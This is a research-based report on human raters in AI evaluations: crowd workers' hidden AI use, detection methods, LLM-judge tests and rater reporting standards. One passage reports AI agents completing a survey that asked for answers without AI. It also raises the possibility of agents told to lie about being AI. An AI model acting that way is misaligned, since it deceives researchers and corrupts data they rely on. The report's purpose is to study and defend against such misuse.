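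Three weeks later, they repeated the task with 720 people and tested ways to discourage AI use. Estimated use was 27.6% without any countermeasure. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers told people directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which can't be copied as text. A vaguer request to summarize "in your own words" had little effect.

The estimate depended heavily on the method. Among people who faced no countermeasure, 15.8% admitted using ChatGPT, and 10.9% left strong traces of it, such as text from ChatGPT's own web page or an impossibly short working time. Of the 31 people in the whole experiment who left such traces, 11 admitted using ChatGPT.

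The AI-generated summaries kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, so a quality check wouldn't have caught them. They also resembled one another more than the human summaries did.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if someone had copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, had pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI for the same five-minute survey. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

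The countermeasures had mixed results. On Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero in a group that the researchers asked not to use AI, but with 50 people per group this could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers blocked copying and pasting, and estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 83.7%, because blocking had removed the main signal of AI use. In the same group, 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation, so some people who can't paste a chatbot's text evidently write worse answers themselves.

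A preprint from 2026, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, reported much lower figures, with a detection tool flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The tool belongs to Prolific, which funded the study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 2.4%, so all the flags at the 12 companies could be mistaken. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents can complete online surveys undetected, objected that outsiders can't check the tool because Prolific hasn't given them access.

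Gordon suspects that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned survey bots. These responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots the researchers ran on the same survey outperformed people on nearly all measures.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 16% and 84% on Mechanical Turk may be due to differences in what the studies looked for. Prolific's tool looks for surveys that a program completed, while Xu and Malkin's rules catch a person who reads the question, asks ChatGPT and pastes the reply. The tasks also differed. Summarizing a medical abstract is hard for a person but takes a chatbot seconds, while most people can say what they think about drones without help. The participants in the Prolific-funded study also had high approval ratings. Mechanical Turk has since closed, so where its workers have gone now matters more than how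 many of them used AI in 2025.

None of these percentages applies directly to rating tasks, because all three studies looked mainly at written answers. A careless rater can click "safe" at random faster than a chatbot can reply. In Xu and Malkin's study, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, although all three chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. Many suspected users had apparently pasted AI text into the open questions and clicked through the rest themselves.

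Even a conscientious lay rater might ask a chatbot, because she wants to mark the warfarin answer correctly and knows she can't judge it herself. She may not feel that she is cheating. Requiring raters to justify their marks could also increase AI use, because it adds writing to the task. The chatbot team should therefore say in its instructions whether raters may look things up, and where.

Automated agents may become a bigger problem. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents, from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, attempt their survey 270 times. Google's Gemini refused every time. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Anthropic's Claude also refused all 30 times, while Perplexity finished seven of 30 attempts, each time ticking a box that said it couldn't guarantee not to use AI. Across all versions of the survey, the agents nearly always identified themselves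 as AI when asked. Requesting answers without AI and asking whether the respondent is AI are therefore worth including, and both take little effort to add. But Xu and Malkin didn't test agents that had been told to lie, which a determined fraudster would tell them to do.

### Contractors dismissed from OpenAI projects

Raters outside anonymous panels also use AI. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do the work. Contractors on one such project read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, for instance on whether they flatter the user.

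Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and saw internal documents. One said that among thousands of workers, "tons" had been caught using AI. Another admitted using it and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. The article doesn't give a count, so readers can't tell from it what share of the ratings came from AI.

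The documents also explain how contractors who review their colleagues' work should detect AI use. These reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the documents call "not reliable", or any other AI, including translation tools and Grammarly. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. The documents tell them not to reveal the reasons for a suspicion, since that would help people hide their AI use, but this also means that a contractor who has done nothing wrong can't answer the accusation.

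A fourth person, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they had chosen responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. Checking for AI use wouldn't catch this, but gold items might.

### Detection methods and false alarms

The simplest method is to have a program judge whether a text sounds like AI. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) tested this on four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so every flag was presumably a false alarm. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 6% of these answers, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged more than 40%. In three surveys from 2023 and 2024, GPT-3.5 flagged about 31%, so AI use had probably become common.

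Even a 6% false-alarm rate is high when few raters use AI. Suppose 80 of 1,000 raters use it, and a detector catches 64 of them. It also flags about 55 of the 920 who don't, so nearly half of the raters it flags did not use AI. With a 40% false-alarm rate, that share would rise to 85%.

The same researchers also generated chatbot answers to the survey questions in advance and flagged responses that closely matched them. At the strictest threshold, they flagged only 0.2% of the answers from 2021 and 2.1% of the later ones. This method produces few false positives but may miss most AI use, because a slightly different prompt produces different text.

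Neither method works when raters only click to give a rating. For that case, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a method in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They collect a language model's own ratings of the items and check whether the raters' marks still correlate with one another after accounting for the model's. For example, if two raters disagree with the model on the same five answers, they probably noticed something in those answers. Raters who copy the model and occasionally click at random disagree with it on different answers. But if most answers are plainly safe, honest raters also match the model, which leaves few disagreements to compare.

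Records of raters' browser activity can help too, but they are easy to misread. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 31% of people copied or pasted something at least once, and many switched to other tabs for innocent reasons. In the chatbot study, a rater who leaves the page may be looking up the drug in a reference work, as a careful rater should. Browser records also don't show when a rater photographs the screen with a phone and asks a chatbot there.

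These records also intrude on people's privacy. Xu and Malkin logged keystrokes, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses, after telling participants they would. A keystroke log can include text that a person typed and then deleted, such as a remark about their own illness. Screen recording, which Xu and Malkin mention as a last resort, could also capture private messages.

Researchers often act on weaker evidence. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of these had noticed AI use. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Speed may be a poor sign, since Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than everyone else (a median of ten minutes, compared with six), though the difference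 was not statistically significant. Seventeen of the 44 had rejected submissions and seven had withheld payment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in the survey.

Given these error rates, a team shouldn't refuse to pay someone because of a detector or a hunch. It can ask at the end whether raters used AI, promise that the answer won't affect their pay, and calculate its results with and without the suspicious ratings.

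### The case for using a model instead of a crowd

If raters may be consulting a chatbot anyway, a team could run a model itself, at lower cost and with a record of the model and its instructions. The case for doing so is stronger if the model also labels better than the crowd, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides evidence that some models can. The study repeated tasks from 14 published political science papers, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes. Thirteen language models and the three authors, all doctoral students in political science or public policy, labelled 100 texts per task. The 165 American crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one task.

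On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with one another, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. The crowd workers consistently agreed with the students less than the models did.

The comparison may favor the models somewhat. The researchers based their instructions on advice for writing prompts and drafted parts of them with GPT-5.5, and the crowd workers followed the same instructions. A repeat with the original, more detailed instructions from three papers gave similar results for the models. The students had training in their field but none in these tasks, and they didn't discuss difficult cases, so a practiced team might have agreed better. The models' being closer to the three students also doesn't show that the models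 were right.

Clarifying the rules for one task also raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level.

The result doesn't apply to every question. A model's rating can't establish whether a reply comforted the person who received it. A model that identifies references to taxes more accurately than a hurried crowd worker may still fail to flag a dangerous dose.

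### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a model may replace human raters on a particular task. At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 items. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, check whether the model or that person better matches the remaining people.
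2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. If the model's share is still significantly higher, the model beats that person.
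5. Repeat this for everyone, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but results varied within a task. On pictures of skin lesions, the models passed for questions about color but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The test's allowance for experts, 0.2, is generous. Suppose three pharmacists agree on all 100 chatbot answers, 90 safe and ten unsafe, and a program marks every answer "safe". Whichever pharmacist the team leaves out, the program does at least as well as that pharmacist on 90% of the answers, and the pharmacist does at least as well as the program on 100%. The allowance lowers the figure the program has to beat from 100% to 80%. Its 90% does so with clear statistical significance, so it passes the test without detecting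 any of the unsafe answers. With an allowance of 0.1, it would fail. Calderon and colleagues describe a modification for unevenly distributed labels, which a safety study with few unsafe answers would need.

Three of the same researchers also worked on a newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's and checks whether alpha falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. The same people don't have to rate every item, so this test suits crowdsourcing better. It would also fail the program that marks everything "safe", because that program's ratings would lower the pharmacists' alpha from 1 to about 0.47.

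Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of 201 combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt, although trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. On one dataset, which had known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

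Both tests require sound human ratings. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak raters to make a model look good, and Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. They recommend their test only where agreement is at least 0.2. But raters can agree and still be wrong. If three lay raters all judge it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a model that makes the same mistake will score higher than one that warns of the bleeding risk.

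The chatbot team would therefore need pharmacists to test a replacement, but the whole study is only three pharmacists rating 100 answers. Such a test is worthwhile when there are many more answers to rate. With 10,000 answers, the same 300 expert ratings could justify using a model for the other 9,900, provided the 100 test answers were a random sample and included enough dangerous ones.

### LLM judges compared with physicians

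*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine LLM judges with ten physicians. Five language models answered questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their exams. The physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

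On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, each physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at an average kappa of 0.709. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority at 0.694. The next best reached 0.616 and the weakest 0.327, so one model's success doesn't show that another will do well. A majority vote of five models scored 0.695, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone. Most of the judges were small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger ones may do better.

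Four of the five models that had supplied answers rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favorably than models from other families rated them. A judge that is lenient with everyone would show the same gap, so this doesn't prove favoritism. Either way, a team that uses such a model to compare its own answers with a competitor's could pick the wrong winner.

The judges also abstained less often than the physicians. The typical physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers overall, and the two that agreed most with the physicians never abstained. Verdicts from these models therefore don't show when a question may need a specialist.

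The physicians saw the flashcard's official answer while rating, and they mostly had to decide whether a short reply was factually correct. Advice to a patient can be correct and still fail to tell them to call an ambulance. Philipp and colleagues state that their results do not establish clinical safety.

A team with 10,000 answers could still use LLM judges to decide what its pharmacists should read. In *Observational Equivalence*, the models disagreed with one another far more on texts that divided the students (about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 0.5) than on other texts (0.08). Pharmacists who read the answers on which several judges disagree would therefore see many of the difficult cases. They should also check a sample of the answers that every judge rated "safe", as they would with human raters.

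## What studies should report about their raters, and what they leave out

Suppose the chatbot team recruited real clinicians, tested its instructions in a pilot and set its exclusion rules in advance. A patient or doctor who later reads that 90% of the chatbot's answers were safe can judge the quality of the rating process only from the team's description of its raters.

### What a reader needs to know

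| What to report | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Where the raters came from | Whether the pool was likely to include people with the right knowledge |
| How the team screened them, and what it checked against a document or register | How many raters might be impostors |
| What they know about the subject, and where that knowledge ends | Which dangers they could have recognized |
| Training and pilot | Whether they understood the task in the same way |
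| The exact instructions | What "safe" means |
| Pay and time per item | Whether they had reason to hurry |
| Numbers of raters, items and ratings per item | How precise the result is, and how far one strict rater could shift it |
| Exclusions, and when the team set the rule | Whether the exclusions could have produced the result |
| Agreement, with the name of the statistic | How consistent the ratings are |
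| Backgrounds and interests that could bias the ratings | In which direction the result may be off |

Studies that call their raters "experts" can easily leave out the limits of what those raters know. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which presents a system that writes surveys of research literature, reports these limits. Its three "domain experts" had research experience in language technology and related areas of AI, but 18 of the 81 surveys they rated were about subjects outside computer science, and the paper states that it did not recruit a specialist for every subject. The raters judged organization, writing, completeness and use of literature, but were not asked to verify every technical claim. Readers can therefore tell that a highly rated survey may still contain technical errors.

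The same paper also reports that none of its three raters was an author, belonged to the authors' laboratory or had worked on the system. Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' audit that gave any details about their raters' backgrounds, 13% had used their own authors as raters. Authors understand the task better than recruits do, but they also want their own system to do well, so a report should state whether the raters knew which system had produced each answer.

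An agreement figure is useful only if readers know what it describes. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* evaluates 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. It gives the reliability of accuracy scores both for one rater (0.647) and for the average of all five (0.902). For the safety ratings, it reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.854 (95% confidence interval 0.771 to 0.922).

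Low agreement is just as important to report. In *Beyond accuracy*, which tested chatbots on questions about health after childbirth, three clinical experts calibrated their ratings, then rated answers without knowing their source. Their agreement on correctness and safety was still poor for one set of questions. The researchers suspect that most of these answers were good, which left few differences for the experts to detect. Had the researchers not mentioned the calibration, readers might have blamed the poor agreement on a lack of training.

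### A model report for the chatbot study

The team could describe its raters like this:

> Twelve clinicians from an online panel rated the answers: five general practitioners, four pharmacists and three nurses, with 3 to 28 years of experience. We found all of them in public registers and checked their identity by video call. None specializes in children's medicine, the subject of eight of the 100 questions. None has worked for the chatbot's developer, but two use the chatbot. The raters did not know which chatbot had written the answers. Six other clinicians first tested the task on 50 other answers, which led us to add the rule that an answer is unsafe if it fails to mention an emergency. The twelve raters then practiced on ten answers with feedback. They could consult reference works but not chatbots. We paid $100 an hour, and a rating took two minutes on average. Each rater judged 25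 answers, and each answer had three raters. Two further clinicians scored below our preregistered pass mark of eight out of ten gold items, so others redid their work. With the original ratings, 91 answers would have counted as safe instead of 90. The majority verdict was "safe" for 90 answers, and the raters were unanimous on 87 (84 safe and three unsafe). Fleiss' kappa was 0.50. When one rater marked an answer "unsafe", another rater of the same answer agreed 55% of the time. The appendix contains the instructions, the gold items and every rating, with codes in place of names.

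This takes fewer than 300 words, and readers can see from it that they should treat the eight verdicts about children with caution. They can also see that six of the 90 "safe" verdicts were two to one, so only 84 answers would count as safe if a single objection made an answer unsafe.

A team that did not check professional registers can still write an honest report, but its first sentence should describe the raters as "twelve people who said they were clinicians". Lamb's evaluation of Patiently AI acknowledged that nobody had verified its panel's credentials, so readers could take this into account.

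### What the existing forms ask about raters

Several groups have published forms that researchers can use to report on their raters. The groups differ in what they consider important about a rater.

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 as a standard way to describe language datasets. The part about annotators covers their age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and training in linguistics or another relevant subject. These details matter most when raters' backgrounds shape their judgments, for instance when they decide whether a comment is insulting. In the chatbot study, the most important detail is that the raters are pharmacists, doctors and nurses, which would fall under training.

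A team answering the questions in CrowdWorkSheets (Díaz et al., 2022) explains which perspectives it looked for or screened out, and whether the people the dataset will affect are represented among its raters. It also describes the platform, the pay and any patterns in the raters' disagreements. These questions would be useful to a team studying whether patients understand the chatbot's answers, because it would have to explain why its raters resemble patients.

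The Human Evaluation Datasheet is the closest fit for the chatbot study because it is designed for experiments in which people judge the output of language systems. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) has questions on how the researchers recruited their raters, the criteria for including or excluding people, what training or practice the raters had, and any other characteristics they "are known to have", with numbers for each subgroup. Belz and Thomson published version 3.0 in 2025.

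However, a team can answer the question about characteristics without saying how it learned them. The explanation beside the question covers any characteristic that the team used for selection or collected during the study. Someone who ticked "nurse" in a profile and someone whose license the team looked up could both be listed on the form as nurses. The chatbot team should therefore also report which characteristics it verified and how.

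Medicine has its own guidelines. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024) sets out a workflow for planning an evaluation, carrying it out, settling disagreements and reviewing the scores. It draws on a review of 142 studies, including how they selected and recruited their evaluators. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting guideline for medical research with language models, includes items on the number of annotators, their background and experience, and the agreement between them.

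The Human Evaluation Datasheet would cover most of what readers of the chatbot study need, and the team could add CrowdWorkSheets' question about perspectives. That question matters for cases such as the feverish four-year-old, where the verdict depends on which pediatricians the team chose.

### Two audits of published papers

Two 2026 studies measured how much computational linguistics papers report about their raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues) covers papers from more years, while Mei and colleagues read more papers by hand.

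Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2018 to 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". They treated each annotation task separately, because one paper may use students to build a dataset and doctors to evaluate a model. Twelve researchers recorded the details of 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand, with at least two people per paper, and settled their disagreements. They then tried six language models on the same papers and chose Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the settled records about as well as the researchers had matched each other before resolving their disagreements (an alpha of 0.61 compared with 0.59). The model then extracted the details of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 other papers.

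Mei and colleagues looked only at evaluations of longer texts written by AI systems. From 1,891 suitable papers, they sampled papers from six conferences in 2024 and 2025, and five people read 284 papers in full. They checked each paper for 20 details and gave credit for any information, even if it was insufficient.

| Detail | Kunilovskaya and colleagues: share of tasks | Mei and colleagues: share of papers |
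|---|---|---|
| Where raters came from | 90.4% (any group, such as students or the authors) | 35% (the recruitment platform) |
| Expertise | 86.5% | – |
| Number of items | 86.0% | 85% |
| Number of raters | – | 77% |
| Instructions | 34.1% (complete enough to repeat the task) | 52% (any instructions) |
| Agreement | – | 46% |
| Pay | – | 29% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% | – |
| Training | 18.7% | 22% (any procedure to ensure quality) |
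| Limitations of the human evaluation | – | 18% |
| Criteria for who could take part | – | 14% |

The largest differences between the columns come from the audits' definitions. The first audit accepted "students rated the texts" as a source, but the second required a platform such as Prolific. The first also counted instructions only if someone else could realistically use them to repeat the task. The audits agree closely where they counted nearly the same thing, such as the number of items.

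The median paper in Mei and colleagues' audit reported seven of the 20 details. Not every detail applies to every study, but the researchers would expect most studies to include about 15 or 16. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Among papers with more than one rater, only 51% gave an agreement figure.

Both audits have weaknesses. Mei and colleagues recorded only the first human evaluation in each paper. Usually one person read each paper, although a lead author rechecked 105 of them. On yes-or-no questions, the three less experienced readers had agreed with the two lead authors 81% of the time, but that figure comes from only five papers. The first audit's search favored papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract. Those papers probably describe it better than others, so reporting across the field may be worse than the table suggests.

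The 86.5% figure for expertise needs the most caution. When two of the researchers independently classified the expertise of a task's raters, they chose the same category only 52% of the time (an alpha of 0.35). One category was for tasks that anyone who knows the language can do, and the 86.5% probably counts these tasks as reporting expertise even if the paper gives no qualifications. A paper also counts as fully reporting expertise if it calls its raters medical experts without naming their field.

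Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers describe raters less fully when the raters evaluate a model than when they build a dataset. Throughout the period studied, papers more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control when reporting evaluations. One likely reason is that a dataset's labels are meant for other researchers, who will ask where they came from. In a paper about a new model, the human evaluation may fill only half a page near the end, but it is often the evidence for the main claim, for example that people prefer the new model or that its answers are safe.

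*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) found similar gaps in an audit of papers that trained programs to classify Twitter posts. Of the 74 papers that collected new human labels, 24% gave no information about who did the labelling and 45% did not give the number of labellers. Only 15% described any training with feedback for labellers. None of the eleven papers that used crowd workers mentioned pay.

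Geiger and colleagues classed labellers as experts or professionals whenever a paper claimed they had any qualification beyond an average person's. They counted one paper because it said its student labellers knew how people use emojis. Mei and colleagues also relied on each paper's own description, and half of the papers that gave details of raters' backgrounds described them as experts. Neither audit measured how many of these claims anyone had verified.

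### What health studies report

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people judged chatbots' answers to medical questions. The studies appeared between 2023 and July 2025, and nearly all tested a version of ChatGPT.

Most panels were small. Of the 71 studies, 22 had one or two raters, 25 had three to five, and 21 had six or more. The other three did not clearly report who the raters were or what the clinicians among them specialized in. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Three orthopedic surgeons may be ideal for rating answers about knee replacements, but they may all miss the same drug interaction.

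Nine studies used both clinicians and other raters, such as patients or students. In some of the others, clinicians judged whether an answer was easy to understand or suitable for patients. Yang and colleagues consider clinicians poorly suited to this task, since a cardiologist can't easily judge how a text about heart failure reads to someone who has never heard the term.

In their review, Yang and colleagues recorded who the raters were, what they judged and which scales they used, but did not systematically record whether the raters had been trained or how well they agreed. They therefore can't give a figure comparable to the 18.7% from computational linguistics. They did collect the limitations that researchers named in their own studies. Some researchers wrote that their raters had too little training, interpreted the same criterion differently or had trouble distinguishing neighboring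 points on the scale.

Yang and colleagues recommend that raters practice before the real evaluation and see a sample answer for each score. They expect this to improve agreement, which is plausible given pilots elsewhere, but their data don't test it. A future review could compare agreement in studies with and without training, if enough studies report both agreement and whether raters were trained.

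### What follows from silence

If a paper doesn't mention a license check, the team may have done one and left it out. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore don't treat missing information as evidence that a practice was missing. Nearly half of the papers Geiger and colleagues reviewed did not mention whether several people had labelled the same items, and only three said that this hadn't been done. Authors rarely write that they skipped something, however, so Geiger and colleagues thought it quite likely that most of the papers that didn't mention this step had skipped it.

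How much silence reveals depends on how often teams report what they do. Suppose half of all teams that recruit clinicians check their licenses, and 30% of those that check mention it. Among the papers that don't mention a check, the share whose authors did one is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%

If 90% of the teams that check said so in their papers, that share would fall to 9%. While reporting is poor, a reader can't conclude much when a paper doesn't mention a check. This hurts careful teams too, because readers can't tell their papers from those of careless teams.

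When a study doesn't report its raters' expertise, readers can't tell whether a "safe" rating came from a pharmacist who checked for drug interactions or a lay rater who has never heard of warfarin.

Suppose another team publishes only this: "Twelve clinicians rated the answers, three per answer. The majority judged 90 of 100 answers safe." But four of the twelve had lied about being clinicians. If the team assigned raters at random, only about 25% of the answers had three real clinicians as raters, and about 24% had two or three impostors.

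To see what this does to the conclusion, assume that each clinician recognizes 90% of dangerous answers, that each impostor recognizes 10%, and that nobody objects to a safe answer. If their errors are otherwise independent, a majority of three real clinicians catches 97% of dangerous answers, whereas three people drawn from the mixed group catch only 71%. In both cases, the majority rejected ten answers:

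| Who the twelve raters were | Dangerous answers that the majority catches | Likely number of dangerous answers | Dangerous answers among the 90 "safe" ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve clinicians | 97% | About 10 | Probably none |
| Eight clinicians, four impostors who recognize half of the dangers | 87% | 11 or 12 | One or two |
| Eight clinicians, four impostors who recognize a tenth of the dangers | 71% | About 14 | About four |

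The published sentence is the same in all three rows. A hospital that showed patients the 90 approved answers would take a much greater risk in the last row than in the first. The middle row applies if lay people would recognize many of the dangers, such as advice to take twenty tablets at once. To tell which row applies, a reader would need to know both how the team checked its raters and what kinds of dangers the answers contained.

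If the team had published every rating with the rater's code and profession, and marked which credentials it had verified, readers could recalculate the result using only the verified raters. Some answers might then have fewer than three ratings, but a large change in the result would still be a reason to doubt it.

### The cost of reporting

Mei and colleagues accept that extra documentation takes time and that a team that changes its model every week may reasonably put speed first. They still want a basic description whenever a paper relies on human ratings, and they want teams to say what they left out for lack of time. For a test that nobody outside the company will see, a note of who rated what may be enough. If the company later advertises the result as evidence of safety, it should give readers the full description.

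Most of the work is in the checks, and a team can report honestly without doing all of them. Looking up twelve licenses may take an afternoon, but a team that skips this can still write "We did not verify credentials" in a few seconds. Reporting becomes slow mainly when a team tries to reconstruct months later how many people failed the screening or what the first version of the instructions was. A team that keeps a record from the first day will already have most of the report.

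Space is a smaller problem than it once was, because many papers now put details in an appendix. Geiger and colleagues pointed to strict page limits and suspected that reviewers sometimes ask authors to cut such details. Of the papers Mei and colleagues read, 20% put the details of their human evaluation only in an appendix, and another 47% split them between the appendix and the main text.

Mei and colleagues also offer a short sample paragraph about their own five readers as a minimum template. It reports 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions and a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section reports 81% and 0.51. The discrepancy doesn't change their findings, but it shows why teams should also publish their ratings, so that anyone can recalculate such figures.

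### Raters' privacy

A detailed description of raters can identify them. In a panel of five, colleagues may easily recognize "a 61-year-old pharmacist from Cork". If the team also publishes every rating with that description, her employer can find out that she called its chatbot dangerous. This risk is common in medicine, since two-thirds of the studies in the health review had five raters or fewer.

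Studies should report only the rater details that matter for the judgment. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting age, gender and political orientation for tasks where these may shape the ratings, but they warn against pressing authors to collect sensitive data when it is unnecessary or unsafe. A team studying a question about drug interactions needs to report the raters' profession and field but can leave out their age. Age and race may be essential in a study of bias, and the group comparison in the EquityMedQA study is hard to interpret because it lacks such details about the professionals.

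A team can also combine small groups, for example by writing "seven pharmacists and nurses" if only one rater is a nurse. It can publish the ratings without any personal details and share the version that lists professions only with researchers who agree to keep it confidential. It should tell raters before they start what it will publish about them, because they can't withdraw a published table.

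Studies can also verify their raters without publishing names. The chatbot team can state that it found all twelve raters in public registers, and a journal editor who doubts this can ask to see the list in confidence.

### Forms that people fill in without better practice

A paper with a completed evaluation datasheet can still leave out how its raters were prepared, just as a paper without one can. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of how well rewritten legal sentences keep their meaning, includes such a datasheet. One question was what training or practice the raters had before the evaluation, and the researchers answered, "Evaluators did not need legal training since they all had domain background knowledge." This answer covers the raters' knowledge of law but not their preparation for the rating task. Two lawyers can understand a sentence equally well and still differ on how much a small change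 in meaning should lower its score.

The researchers may well have explained the scale in detail, and according to the form, raters could ask questions before they started. But someone who only counts answered questions would count this one as answered. Mei and colleagues point out that authors complete such checklists themselves, and that reviewers rarely check whether the answers are accurate or complete. Geiger and colleagues similarly warned that a checklist should not become "an end in itself". They suggest asking whether a reader with enough money and access to the same kind of raters could repeat the labelling from the description.

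Specific questions can make it harder for teams to give uninformative answers. A team can answer "Did you verify your raters' expertise?" with a simple yes, but it has to have checked a register to say which one it used and how many applicants it did not find there. Reviewers can also question the number. If a team found all 200 applicants in a register, a reviewer might ask how it dealt with people who had given someone else's name.

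### Did the 2022 checklist help?

In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist, in which authors answer questions about their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether papers reported more about their annotators afterwards. They scored each annotation task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported, so a paper with a single rater, for example, lost no points for not reporting agreement. They compared the average scores from 2022 onwards with a continuation of the earlier trend.

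The scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, made a small jump in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

The ACL's checklist may still have improved reporting. It was based on one that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced in 2021, so authors may have begun to report more a year before the ACL's version appeared. For some kinds of study, the scores did rise sharply around 2021. If checklists caused part of that rise, they also steepened the trend against which the ACL's checklist was judged.

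The earlier trend might also have slowed on its own, because authors add the easy details first, such as the number of raters, and a score can't rise above 100%. The checklist may therefore have sustained an improvement that would otherwise have stopped. Or authors may have been getting better at reporting for other reasons, in which case the checklist only listed what they already did.

The mix of studies also changed after 2022. Far more papers used raters to evaluate models, and these papers report less, which lowers the average. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores for both model evaluations and dataset building levelled off at about the same time. An average over many details can also hide more frequent reporting of some, such as pay, and less frequent reporting of others.

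The comparison covers only four years before the checklist was introduced and includes no similar group of conferences without one. It also measures only what papers report, so it would miss a team that raised its raters' pay because of the checklist but didn't mention it. A conference could test a checklist more directly by giving it to a random half of its authors before they recruit raters. It could then compare the two groups' papers and ask both groups for their records of screening, training and pay.
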